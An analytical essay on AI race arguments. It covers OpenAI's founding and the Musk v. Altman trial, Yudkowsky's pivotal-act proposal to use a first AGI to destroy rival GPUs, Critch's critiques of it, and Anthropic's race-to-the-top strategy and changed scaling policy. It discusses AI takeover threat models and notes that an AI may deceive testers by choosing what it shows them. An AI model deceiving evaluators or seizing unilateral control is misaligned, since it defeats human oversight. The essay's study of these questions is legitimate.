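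Brockman had a different idea of how to keep OpenAI responsible. In reply to Musk's warning, he wrote that they should try their best to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into safety, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He added that they should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. But he also wanted to grow OpenAI from about 100 people to 900 in two years, and thought it was uniquely on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Six years later, Bengio wrote that nobody yet knew how to make AGI behave as intended.

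In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns and left the nonprofit in charge. A 2022 message that OpenAI published says its leaders saw no other way to raise the capital they needed, and that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it. On paper this was the kind of structure Sutskever and Brockman had wanted in 2017, since the company could raise money from investors without giving one of them control.

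In November 2023 OpenAI's directors, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman as chief executive. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* recounts that he returned five days later, after employees protested. Two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. Whether or not the dismissal was wise, the board had the legal authority to remove Altman but could not make its decision last. The employees' ability to leave gave them a great deal of influence, but in this case it protected the chief executive from his board.

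### Musk v. Altman

Musk alleged that Altman and Brockman had taken about $38 million in donations from him for a charity and turned it into a business that enriched them. In January 2026 a federal judge refused to decide the case in OpenAI's favour without a trial, as Law360 reported, and the trial opened in Oakland, California, in April. Musk testified that he had supported having a for-profit entity but objected to it overshadowing the nonprofit, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he had sued because he could not control it and now owned a competitor, xAI.

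The emails support parts of both accounts. Musk backed a for-profit company in 2017 and wanted to control it. But after the negotiation collapsed, the others told him they would continue as a nonprofit, and Brockman repeated that aim in January 2018. By March, Zilis was telling Musk about a plan to let companies invest for a return of up to 50 times their money.

In his testimony, Altman repeated the objection from 2017. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person ..." According to The American Bazaar, he said the founders had refused to trade control for easier fundraising, although Musk had told them that a single tweet from him would make the company worth a great deal.

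The same standard applies to Altman, and other witnesses described him as hard to oversee. According to Fortune (2026), Toner said the board had acted on a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his "resistance of board oversight". Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). But Sutskever had also signed the letter supporting Altman's return, which he said he did to keep the company from being destroyed. Sutskever had worked with Altman for years, and his testimony is evidence that the doubts of 2017 had lasted, but it does not establish that Altman wanted personal control of AGI.

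The trial also revealed that Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. In 2017 he had admitted that the prospect of much less money was affecting his judgement. This gives outsiders a good reason not to rely on his judgement alone, though it doesn't show that money decided his later choices.

According to The Decoder (2026), OpenAI's lawyers argued in court that the company had to restructure to compete in the expensive race against Google DeepMind. The founders had offered the nonprofit as the reason to trust them more than Google, and now the lawyers gave competition with Google as the reason to change it. OpenAI did need the capital, but it lost part of what was supposed to make it different.

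The court dismissed Musk's claims without deciding who was right. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict. She had made clear early on that she did not want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicts that an appeal would concern a narrow legal point, such as when a reasonable person should have realised that OpenAI had changed.

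### More labs in the race

Sutskever and Brockman noticed that people who feared a dictatorship at Google were about to make one possible at OpenAI, and they said so in an email before signing. As founders whom Musk wanted to keep, they had more leverage than an ordinary employee. People who joined OpenAI later probably didn't know about the email until the lawsuit made it public, about seven years after it was written.

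They objected to Musk's control but still wanted OpenAI to win, and in the same email they told him that joining forces gave them the greatest chance of success. After the break Musk pursued AI at Tesla, and in 2023 he started xAI, so the quarrel over who could be trusted to compete with Google produced another competitor. MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) reported that by August 2026 xAI was asking the Ninth Circuit to revive a separate suit accusing OpenAI of poaching xAI's engineers to get trade secrets.

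By one of the founders' own standards, this was partly a success. Brockman wrote in a 2016 draft answer for *Wired* that many AI agents of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check, and several strong labs are harder for one person to dominate than a single lab run by Google. But rivalry can also make every lab less willing to slow down for safety. Nobody knows how fast Google would have moved without OpenAI, so the emails are not enough to settle whether founding it made the world safer. They show that its founders hardly discussed whether a new competitor would speed Google up.

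## The pivotal act: using the first safe AGI to stop all other projects

Under the race argument, a responsible lab should reach powerful AI first, but others can still build it later. If a badly built AGI could kill everyone, a lab that wins the race and runs its own AGI safely has only postponed the disaster until a less careful lab catches up. Some people who worry about this have concluded that the winner must use its AGI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, a step they call a pivotal act.

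The idea comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to MIRI's own history, its goal in 2000 was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky then realised that alignment (getting such an AI to share human values) would be a serious problem, and the institute turned to that problem.

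Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is deliberately strict because researchers can link almost any useful work to humanity's survival through a long enough chain of reasoning. Curing cancer does not qualify. A possible example is using a limited AI to copy fifty researchers' minds into computers and run them 10,000 times faster, so that they could work on alignment without hurrying. Some pivotal acts would harm nobody, but most of the debate has been about acts in which one lab shuts down all the others.

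### Why one safe AGI would not be enough

Yudkowsky gave his reasoning in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He wrote that graphics processors (GPUs) are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing the methods for using them. He expected that two years after the leading actor became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If the most powerful actors agreed to hold back, that would only buy time, because weaker ones would eventually be able to build AGI. The one exception he allowed was a complete halt to hardware and software progress across the whole Earth.

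Building something weak and safe would not help either. A sponge is very safe, he wrote, but building one does not prevent Facebook AI Research, his example of a lab whose leaders dismissed safety, from destroying the world six months later. The first lab with AGI therefore has to use it, while few others have AGI, for a task large enough to "flip the gameboard".

Many readers hoped that a milder task would do, but Yudkowsky concluded that "there are no pivotal weak acts." He argued that if people could already do the task, they would not need to wait for AGI. If they cannot, it is because other actors of about the same strength stand in their way, and an AI that could overcome those actors would have to do things its makers could not work out for themselves. Such an AI would be too capable to be safe through weakness alone.

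This argument is strong for technical tasks but weaker where the obstacle is that other people disagree, because a frightening demonstration of AI might change their minds.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", in which tiny machines designed by an AGI find and destroy the chips. He did not recommend it, because the machines would have to work safely all over the world, which would make the AGI needlessly hard to align. But he thought every real candidate was too far outside acceptable politics to discuss calmly, so he chose an example he could disown if anyone was outraged. He called it a "mild overestimate" of the power a real pivotal act would need. He did not think a proposed alignment method would save anyone unless it could produce an AI that was both safe and able to burn all the GPUs.

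He doubted that anybody would manage this. He wrote that he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and that the field was not on course to achieve even that.

MIRI (2017) had given a more hopeful version when it explained its strategy to donors. It worked backwards from a good long-term future. To reach one, humanity would need a stable period to decide what it wanted, and before that somebody would have to end the acute danger from AGI. MIRI thought the most likely way to end it was for one project to build an aligned AGI with only the abilities this task required. The project would need strong secrecy, "trustworthy command", a commitment to the common good, and a large enough lead to spend a long time on safety. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all of MIRI's conditions.

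MIRI also warned that anyone who rushed to lock in one idea of the best future would probably make catastrophic mistakes. It wanted the act to give everyone more time, not to let the winners choose the future by themselves. This answers part of the worry about concentration of power. But factories can replace burnt chips, so whoever burnt them would need lasting power over everyone else, even if they sincerely wanted only to give everyone more time. They would have to keep watching the factories, perhaps for decades, and decide who was allowed to build computers.

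A pivotal act also changes which premises the race argument needs. The rival only has to be careless, not cruel or undemocratic, so the argument applies as much to a lab across the street as to one in Beijing. The lead only has to last long enough for the leader to carry out the act. The shrinking gap between American and Chinese models counts against lasting dominance, but it would make a believer in pivotal acts more anxious to act quickly. A smaller gap would also leave the lab less time to find out whether its own AGI was safe.

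### Critch's missing step

Andrew Critch, another researcher who takes the risk of extinction seriously, published two critiques of pivotal acts in 2022. In the earlier one, he wrote that he had heard the same argument from dozens of people and that at least a dozen of them were not joking. He set it out in three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it extremely carefully.
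2. If the first group to build AGI makes it safe but allows other projects to continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to develop ways of attacking other groups' hardware, and destroy it.

Critch agreed with both premises, except that he wanted to replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". But he argued that the conclusion does not follow, because a group with AGI does not have to use it to shut down the others itself. The argument for a pivotal act depends on the assumption that the engineers must do everything themselves. Before a company reaches AGI, though, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless, and the outsiders can then help to regulate everyone.

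Later events give this some support. MIRI credits ChatGPT's success with starting a much wider discussion of extinction risk in 2023, and reported in 2024 that policymakers had joined the discussion and that its quality had greatly improved. A product that anyone could try had done much of what Critch hoped a demonstration would do. But getting people to discuss a danger is much easier than getting governments to stop it, and Critch's step works only if governments act before a careless lab finishes its AGI.

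Critch also argued that intending a pivotal act would do harm long before anyone had an AGI to carry it out. Other institutions would distrust a lab that planned to break into their computers or destroy their equipment, and would not want to work with it. The lab would have to hire people who could tolerate being so hostile to the rest of the world. As the lab grew and its staff no longer all knew one another, they would start to suspect colleagues with more ordinary opinions of being disloyal to the plan. If the lab eventually got a powerful technology, its staff would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could shut the lab down or defend themselves.

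Employees who changed jobs would also spread word of the plan. Rival labs would then fear for their property and perhaps their safety, which would give them a new reason to reach AGI first. In his second critique, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch added that a chief executive should also be nervous about employees willing to violate others' boundaries for the greater good, because they might leave with a thumb drive and use the AGI against their employer.

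Critch did not offer data for these predictions. The founding of OpenAI is some evidence for the one about racing, since a poorly supported fear of Demis Hassabis helped persuade its founders to build a competitor. A lab that really planned to shut down its rivals would probably frighten them much more.

Critch thought humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI had escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country was building one unsafely. His example was a non-nuclear device that disables electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. But he opposed AGI labs planning to build and use such things themselves. A lab that did so would judge whether there was an emergency, carry out the attack, and benefit from the removal of its competitors. Governments can abuse this power too, and might sabotage each other's projects to deter one another, but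 courts, legislatures and voters may at least be able to challenge a government's decision.

### Is there a gentler way?

Yudkowsky replied that it sounded obviously impossible for humanity to develop this emergency capability. He suggested that Critch first try to get a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He thought this should be far easier, and if the world could not manage it, he saw no reason to expect the world to manage AGI.

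In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch separated the result humanity needs from the way humanity gets there. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse devices disables any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. He would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed parts of it. He thought a process would be safer, because it would not change the whole world at once, and easier, because the people involved would not keep alarming everyone else, though he did not predict that humanity would succeed.

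Yudkowsky replied in the first comment on the post. He asked what "way more secure" meant, who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use on countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" because he wanted "to be frank about these things being scary". He argued that Critch's idea sounded less frightening because it was vague, and that nobody could tell whether it was until Critch made it more precise.

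This is a fair criticism of the immune system. Critch asked readers to assume that it would work so that he could discuss how it might come about, and a worldwide network that disables computers would be alarming whoever ran it. But nobody could evaluate Yudkowsky's plan either, because "burn all GPUs" stood in for a real act that he did not name. A process also has an advantage even when its details are unclear at the start. States and companies would have to agree on each part before building it, and they could object to the parts they thought dangerous. Outsiders would have no chance to object to a secret plan inside one lab.

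A better reply for Yudkowsky would have been that a gentler plan may do less damage itself but leave the world in more danger. If several governments spend five years negotiating over pulse devices and a careless lab builds a fatal AGI in the third year, the negotiations will not have prevented the disaster. The strength of this reply depends on how close the careless lab is to building AGI and how likely its AGI is to be fatal. Yudkowsky thought disaster was nearly certain without a pivotal act, so almost any alternative seemed too slow to him. Someone who puts that risk at 10% has much more reason to worry about the act itself going wrong.

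The forceful plan also has practical problems. Another participant in these discussions asked Yudkowsky whether the nearest government would simply arrest the team and take its AGI. He conceded that he did not see how the situation could realistically arise, even if someone had solved alignment. His best suggestion was that Hassabis might make an emergency pact with Singapore. He did not expect any current owner of a big lab, or its government, to knowingly go along with a deliberate pivotal act.

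A critic replying to *pivotal acts means something specific*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the term "pivotal act" pushes people to think up heroic actions. The critic wrote that people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic changes. Aviation, for example, became safe through thousands of small improvements. Yudkowsky would answer that aviation engineers could learn from crashes, while the first serious failure of an AGI might leave nobody to learn from it.

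### The unilateralist's curse

Even if a pivotal act could sometimes be right, each lab able to carry one out would have to judge whether it was right at that moment, and some would judge wrongly. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations in which any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step that affects everyone.

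Imagine that the step would in fact be harmful, and that each of n actors independently has a probability p of mistaking it for a good one. Each actor holds back with probability 1 − p, so all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p, each lab's chance of mistakenly going ahead, is 10%, the chance that at least one lab does so is 41% with five labs and 65% with ten, even though no lab is less careful than before.

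Bostrom and colleagues also connect p to how harmful the step is. In their model, each actor's estimate of the step's value is the true value plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, each actor has about a 16% chance of thinking the step is good. With four such actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

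This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Similarly, the lab that carried out a pivotal act would probably be the one with the highest opinion of its own AGI or the lowest opinion of its rivals. That should worry a lab that is alone in wanting to act.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" as the remedy. Actors should be less willing to act alone, for example by following existing laws or accepting a majority vote even if they still disagree. An actor that cannot consult the others can require stronger evidence before it acts. In one version of the model, where good and bad steps are equally likely beforehand, each of two actors should go ahead only if it estimates the step's value at more than 0.54. With four actors, the threshold rises to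 1.

The calculation adds nothing if only one lab has AGI, because n is then 1. It also assumes that errors are independent, but labs that read the same essays will tend to make the same mistakes. The chance that at least one of them goes wrong is therefore lower than the formula gives, but their agreement is also less reassuring. The curse applies to blocking a good step as well as to taking a bad one. If a worldwide halt to AI needs every major power to join, one government that wrongly thinks the halt is harmful can block it. Critch's pivotal processes are also open to this problem.

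Bostrom and colleagues discuss an awkward case for their principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history that revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so he would have stayed silent if he had followed a vote among them. One possible answer is that the vote should include outsiders, many of whom might have supported him. A lab that applied the same test to a pivotal act would have to ask what almost everyone on Earth would think of it, because almost everyone would be affected.

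Another of their examples is Joseph Rotblat, who at first decided to tell no one that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction. When war broke out, he told colleagues because of the German threat, which by this account set off Britain's bomb project. He later thought he had overestimated that threat.

### MIRI's turn to an international halt

MIRI, the institute most closely associated with pivotal acts, now campaigns for an international halt to frontier AI development instead. In 2020 its leaders became pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time. In 2023 it adopted a policy-first strategy aimed at an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The following year it said its objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. By 2026 it was calling such a shutdown "the only reasonable response" until someone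 solves the alignment problem.

According to MIRI's *Summary*, its technical governance team published an example of such an agreement in November 2025, in a report of more than fifty pages. A version appeared in a conference's proceedings in July 2026 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). It combines legal bans on dangerous AI research with several ways of verifying that countries obey them. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be enough to hold off superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. They also admit that the political will does not yet exist. MIRI has collected Chinese statements in favour of international cooperation on AI in a memo, which it updated in October 2026. These statements suggest that China might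 at least be willing to talk.

MIRI's new position is closer to its old one than it first appears. A worldwide halt is the exception Yudkowsky allowed in *AGI Ruin*, and like a pivotal act, it is meant to stop everybody from building a dangerous AGI. But governments would carry it out openly and by agreement, without needing an AGI first. It looks a lot like what Critch called a pivotal process, and it is much more detailed than his immune system proposal. Yudkowsky's questions still apply, because someone would have to monitor the world's computing power and deal with countries that refused.

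A pivotal act requires a safe AGI, and MIRI had long treated building one as the hardest part of the plan. Progress on alignment was too slow, so MIRI lost confidence that anyone would solve it in time and came to favour a halt. A lab leader who quoted Yudkowsky today in defence of a pivotal act would be citing someone whose institute wants that leader's lab to stop too.

### What an employee would have to take on trust

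In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch wrote that no successful AGI lab was then aiming to carry out a pivotal act, at least not alone. But suppose a chief executive told the staff that their AGI was safe, that a reckless competitor was a few months behind, and that the company had to shut the competitor down before it was too late.

The staff would have to believe that the AGI was safe. According to *AGI Ruin*, an AI that understands its situation can deceive people by choosing what to show them, so good behaviour in tests would not prove that it was safe. Yudkowsky also argued that if humans could foresee all the effects of an AI's plan, the AI would be too weak to carry out a pivotal act, so nobody could properly check the plan before it began. Employees would therefore be relying on the chief executive's decision to trust an AGI whose plan the chief executive could not verify.

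They would also have to accept what they were told about the competitor. The evidence would probably be secret, and a deadline of a few months would leave little time to question it. Most of the staff at Los Alamos apparently did not hear until much later that Germany had no bomb.

An employee might find it easier to judge the claim that there was no time to involve anyone else. A company would see AGI coming, so its leaders would have had months or years to show governments and outside experts what their systems could do. Leaders who tried this and were ignored should be able to name the people they approached. If they kept everything to themselves, they would be partly responsible for the shortage of time.

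Finally, the staff would have to trust the company to give up its power afterwards. Sutskever and Brockman doubted a similar promise from Musk when OpenAI was still small. A company that had just disabled every other AI project would be much harder to hold to its word, and it might no longer need its employees. Most employees might not hear of the plan until it had been carried out, because it would depend on secrecy and need very few people.

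## Anthropic: a safety-minded company at the frontier, and a lead for democracies

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before he left to found Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues. The company gives two reasons for building a technology it considers dangerous. The first is that a careful lab at the frontier can make other labs more careful. The second is that democracies need to stay well ahead of authoritarian states, above all China. These reasons are separate, though people often treat them as one. A lab could raise safety standards throughout the industry even if its country had no lead, and a country could be two years ahead while its companies cut corners to beat one another.

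### The race to the top

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the argument about companies the "race to the top". He starts from the view that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how people build and govern AI, so a careful company can lower it for everyone. Such a company can publish its safety techniques for others to use. Its reputation attracts researchers, so its rivals have to match its practices or lose people. If it also describes in detail the risks it finds, governments and voters can oversee the whole industry better.

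Amodei's main example comes from hiring. Many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. This is believable, because frontier labs compete hard for a small number of researchers. But he doesn't name the practice, and the pressure probably works best for practices that are easy to adopt. A rival is much more likely to publish a safety report to win over a good candidate than to delay its best model by six months.

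Amodei insists that the race to the top is not a sprint to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. It does not depend on the decisive-lead premise, and a company in second place could still take part, but the company does need to be near the front. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports an October 2026 post in which Amodei said that the strategy works only for a company at the frontier. A month later he wrote that it works best for the leader but also to some extent for others. He also conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field", which is the critics' main objection.

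So the argument depends on whether Anthropic reduces risk more by making its rivals safer than it adds by bringing everyone to dangerous capabilities sooner. Amodei believes the world faces less risk than it would without Anthropic. Nobody can observe that world, just as nobody can observe one without OpenAI. But outsiders can check whether rivals copied Anthropic and what Anthropic gave up.

### What rivals copied and what Anthropic gave up

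The best evidence of copying concerns the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic published in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous capability and required stricter safeguards against misuse and model theft at each level. In a post reviewing the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Some companies also built similar filters against bioweapons, and California, New York and the EU began to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

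The timing fits the race to the top, although the alarm about AI that followed ChatGPT was pushing every lab in the same direction. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a LessWrong essay by CA23 (2026), calls the strategy "deeply flawed" but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Anthropic's own assessment is mixed. The company had hoped that reaching a dangerous threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but this mostly did not happen, and the US federal government put competitiveness first.

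After a draft AI bill from Anthropic leaked, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI wrote that Anthropic's answer to the backlash was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. In October 2026, Amodei replied to Calvin with a list of nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. He conceded that the company could have handled some of Calvin's points better.

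The most striking decision was to delay the general release of the Mythos models, which can find software flaws and chain them into attacks. According to Constantin, Anthropic had the first of these models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards. Until then, it gave access only to a few cyber-defence partners. Amodei thought the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also listed biological safeguards so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic, its role in California's safety law SB 53, and its refusal to serve companies under Chinese control.

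Holding back a leading product for four months is a real sacrifice, and so some evidence of sincerity, but Amodei estimated the size of that sacrifice himself. Delaying a release also doesn't necessarily delay research, since a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Refusing Chinese customers serves the aim of keeping democracies ahead more than it raises anyone's safety standards.

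The evidence on acceleration is less favourable. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, while Amodei was calling for slower progress. A company that doubles its pace gives its rivals a reason to hurry, though this finding does not show that Anthropic sped up anyone else.

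In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares of MIRI, posting as So8res, makes a different objection. He says he has no confident answer to whether people may build a technology that threatens everyone because they expect to do it more safely than the competition. But he argues that anyone who does so must also do everything in their power to change the circumstances. On this view, Anthropic must also work as hard as it can to make the race unnecessary. Amodei's proposals for slowing frontier AI development partly answer this objection, but he still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

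### The promise to pause

Until February 2026, the RSP contained Anthropic's clearest promise to put safety before competition. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic met one test of the policy in May 2025, when it turned on its third level of safeguards for some models without being sure they had crossed the threshold. It had left the fourth level and above largely undefined.

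Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the promise. It separates the steps the company plans to take regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's stated reason depends on what its competitors do. Under the old policy, it promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever others did. In the new document, it calls AI safety a collective action problem, because the world's safety depends on all developers. If a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

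Anthropic also gave reasons other than competition. Tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. The political climate had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to implement some of the strongest safeguards alone, since a report by the research organisation RAND describes the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible". In public, the company stressed competition. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a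 company statement citing "heightened competition" and the lack of regulation.

This decision had to rest mainly on competition. Under the old policy, Anthropic's inability to build a safeguard was a reason to stop. It became a reason to rewrite the policy only if stopping would do no good because others would continue. This inevitability premise may well be true, since one company's pause would reduce the total risk only a little if several others were close behind and ignored it.

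But the premise is hard to reconcile with the race to the top. If Anthropic's example is powerful enough to change its rivals' behaviour, a pause might change it too. Amodei could answer that rivals copy practices that let them stay competitive and would not copy a pause, but then his strategy is weakest where the most is at stake. Anthropic's example could also discourage others from making safety commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and he asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

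In fairness to Anthropic, it could have kept the old wording and defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply. It says it rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. It replaced the old promise with commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
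- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" here means, roughly, able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research. None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay when it is level with a competitor whose precautions are weak, which is the situation the race argument describes. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence is clear.

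In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, goes slightly further and says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the list does not cover, though this is much weaker than a promise to pause. The new policy adds some outside checks, including expert review of published Risk Reports in certain circumstances, and it bars agreements that would stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. But since July Anthropic need only show the completely unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. The rest receive a version with minimal redactions. The company cited highly sensitive information and its own growth as reasons. The change may be reasonable, but it means some employees can no longer check all the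 evidence behind a decision to continue.

### A lead for democracies

The argument about countries is older than these changes. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, by securing its supply of chips and limiting its adversaries' access to them. The coalition would use AI for military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it, until its opponents found it better to join than to compete.

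*Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Amodei published in June 2026, described the coalition in more detail. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, deny them to adversaries, and defend one another with AI. They would also coordinate their safety rules and would have to reject AI-powered repression at home. Each country would keep authority over its own affairs, and the coalition would ideally grow to include the whole world. Amodei considered this urgent because a country three years behind in AI might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

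This version of the argument pays more attention than most to whether one's own side can be trusted. Amodei doubts that AI can safely be left entirely to either governments or companies. He wants a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, limits on bulk surveillance, and courts or review panels able to switch autonomous weapons off. These protections would matter a great deal if the coalition won, but his plan for denying chips does not require them to be in place first.

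Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition between the United States and China, estimates that American models were at least several months ahead in May 2026. It says the United States might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it acted quickly. In the paper's good scenario, China doesn't get AI comparable to the best American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to set the rules. In its bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind and China puts them to use faster, including in its army and its surveillance.

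The case rests mainly on compute. The paper cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. Testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) had already called advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up.

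This large compute gap had produced a lead of only several months. Anthropic says this is because Chinese labs get round the controls by using smuggled chips, renting American chips in data centres abroad, and running "distillation attacks", in which thousands of fake accounts collect an American model's answers to train a copy. Prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Executives at leading Chinese labs also complain of a lack of compute. But extra compute may produce a smaller lead than Anthropic expects, especially if good ideas spread quickly. Abiri's figures, in which the American lead shrank despite about ten times the infrastructure, are consistent with both explanations. The target of 12 to 24 months is therefore a forecast about policies that nobody had fully tried.

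Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these policies, because distillation helps competitors copy its product. But it has also given up some business, for example by turning away customers under Chinese control.

The paper warns that the word "race" suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, and it describes a continuing contest instead. Yet it still relies on a moderate form of the decisive-lead premise, because it predicts that, as AI takes over more of the research, an advantage in compute will compound into better algorithms and then into "a durable lead in AI itself".

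The paper supports the worse-rival premise with evidence about how China's government uses its power and how careful Chinese labs are. The government already uses AI for censorship and for surveillance in Xinjiang. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In US government tests using a common method of getting round safeguards, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for American models. These figures support the claim that Chinese labs guard less against misuse, but they are weaker evidence about which country's labs would lose control of a much more powerful system. They also suggest that the race to the top has had little effect in China, where Anthropic does not compete with local labs for customers and rarely competes with them for staff.

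According to the paper, a close race would also push companies to release models before taking prudent precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate, while a large American lead would make talks with China on AI safety more productive.

### Does a bigger lead make the leader safer?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model that can test the claim about close races. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The model has these variables:

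- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 it does not mind at all, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

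Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0.

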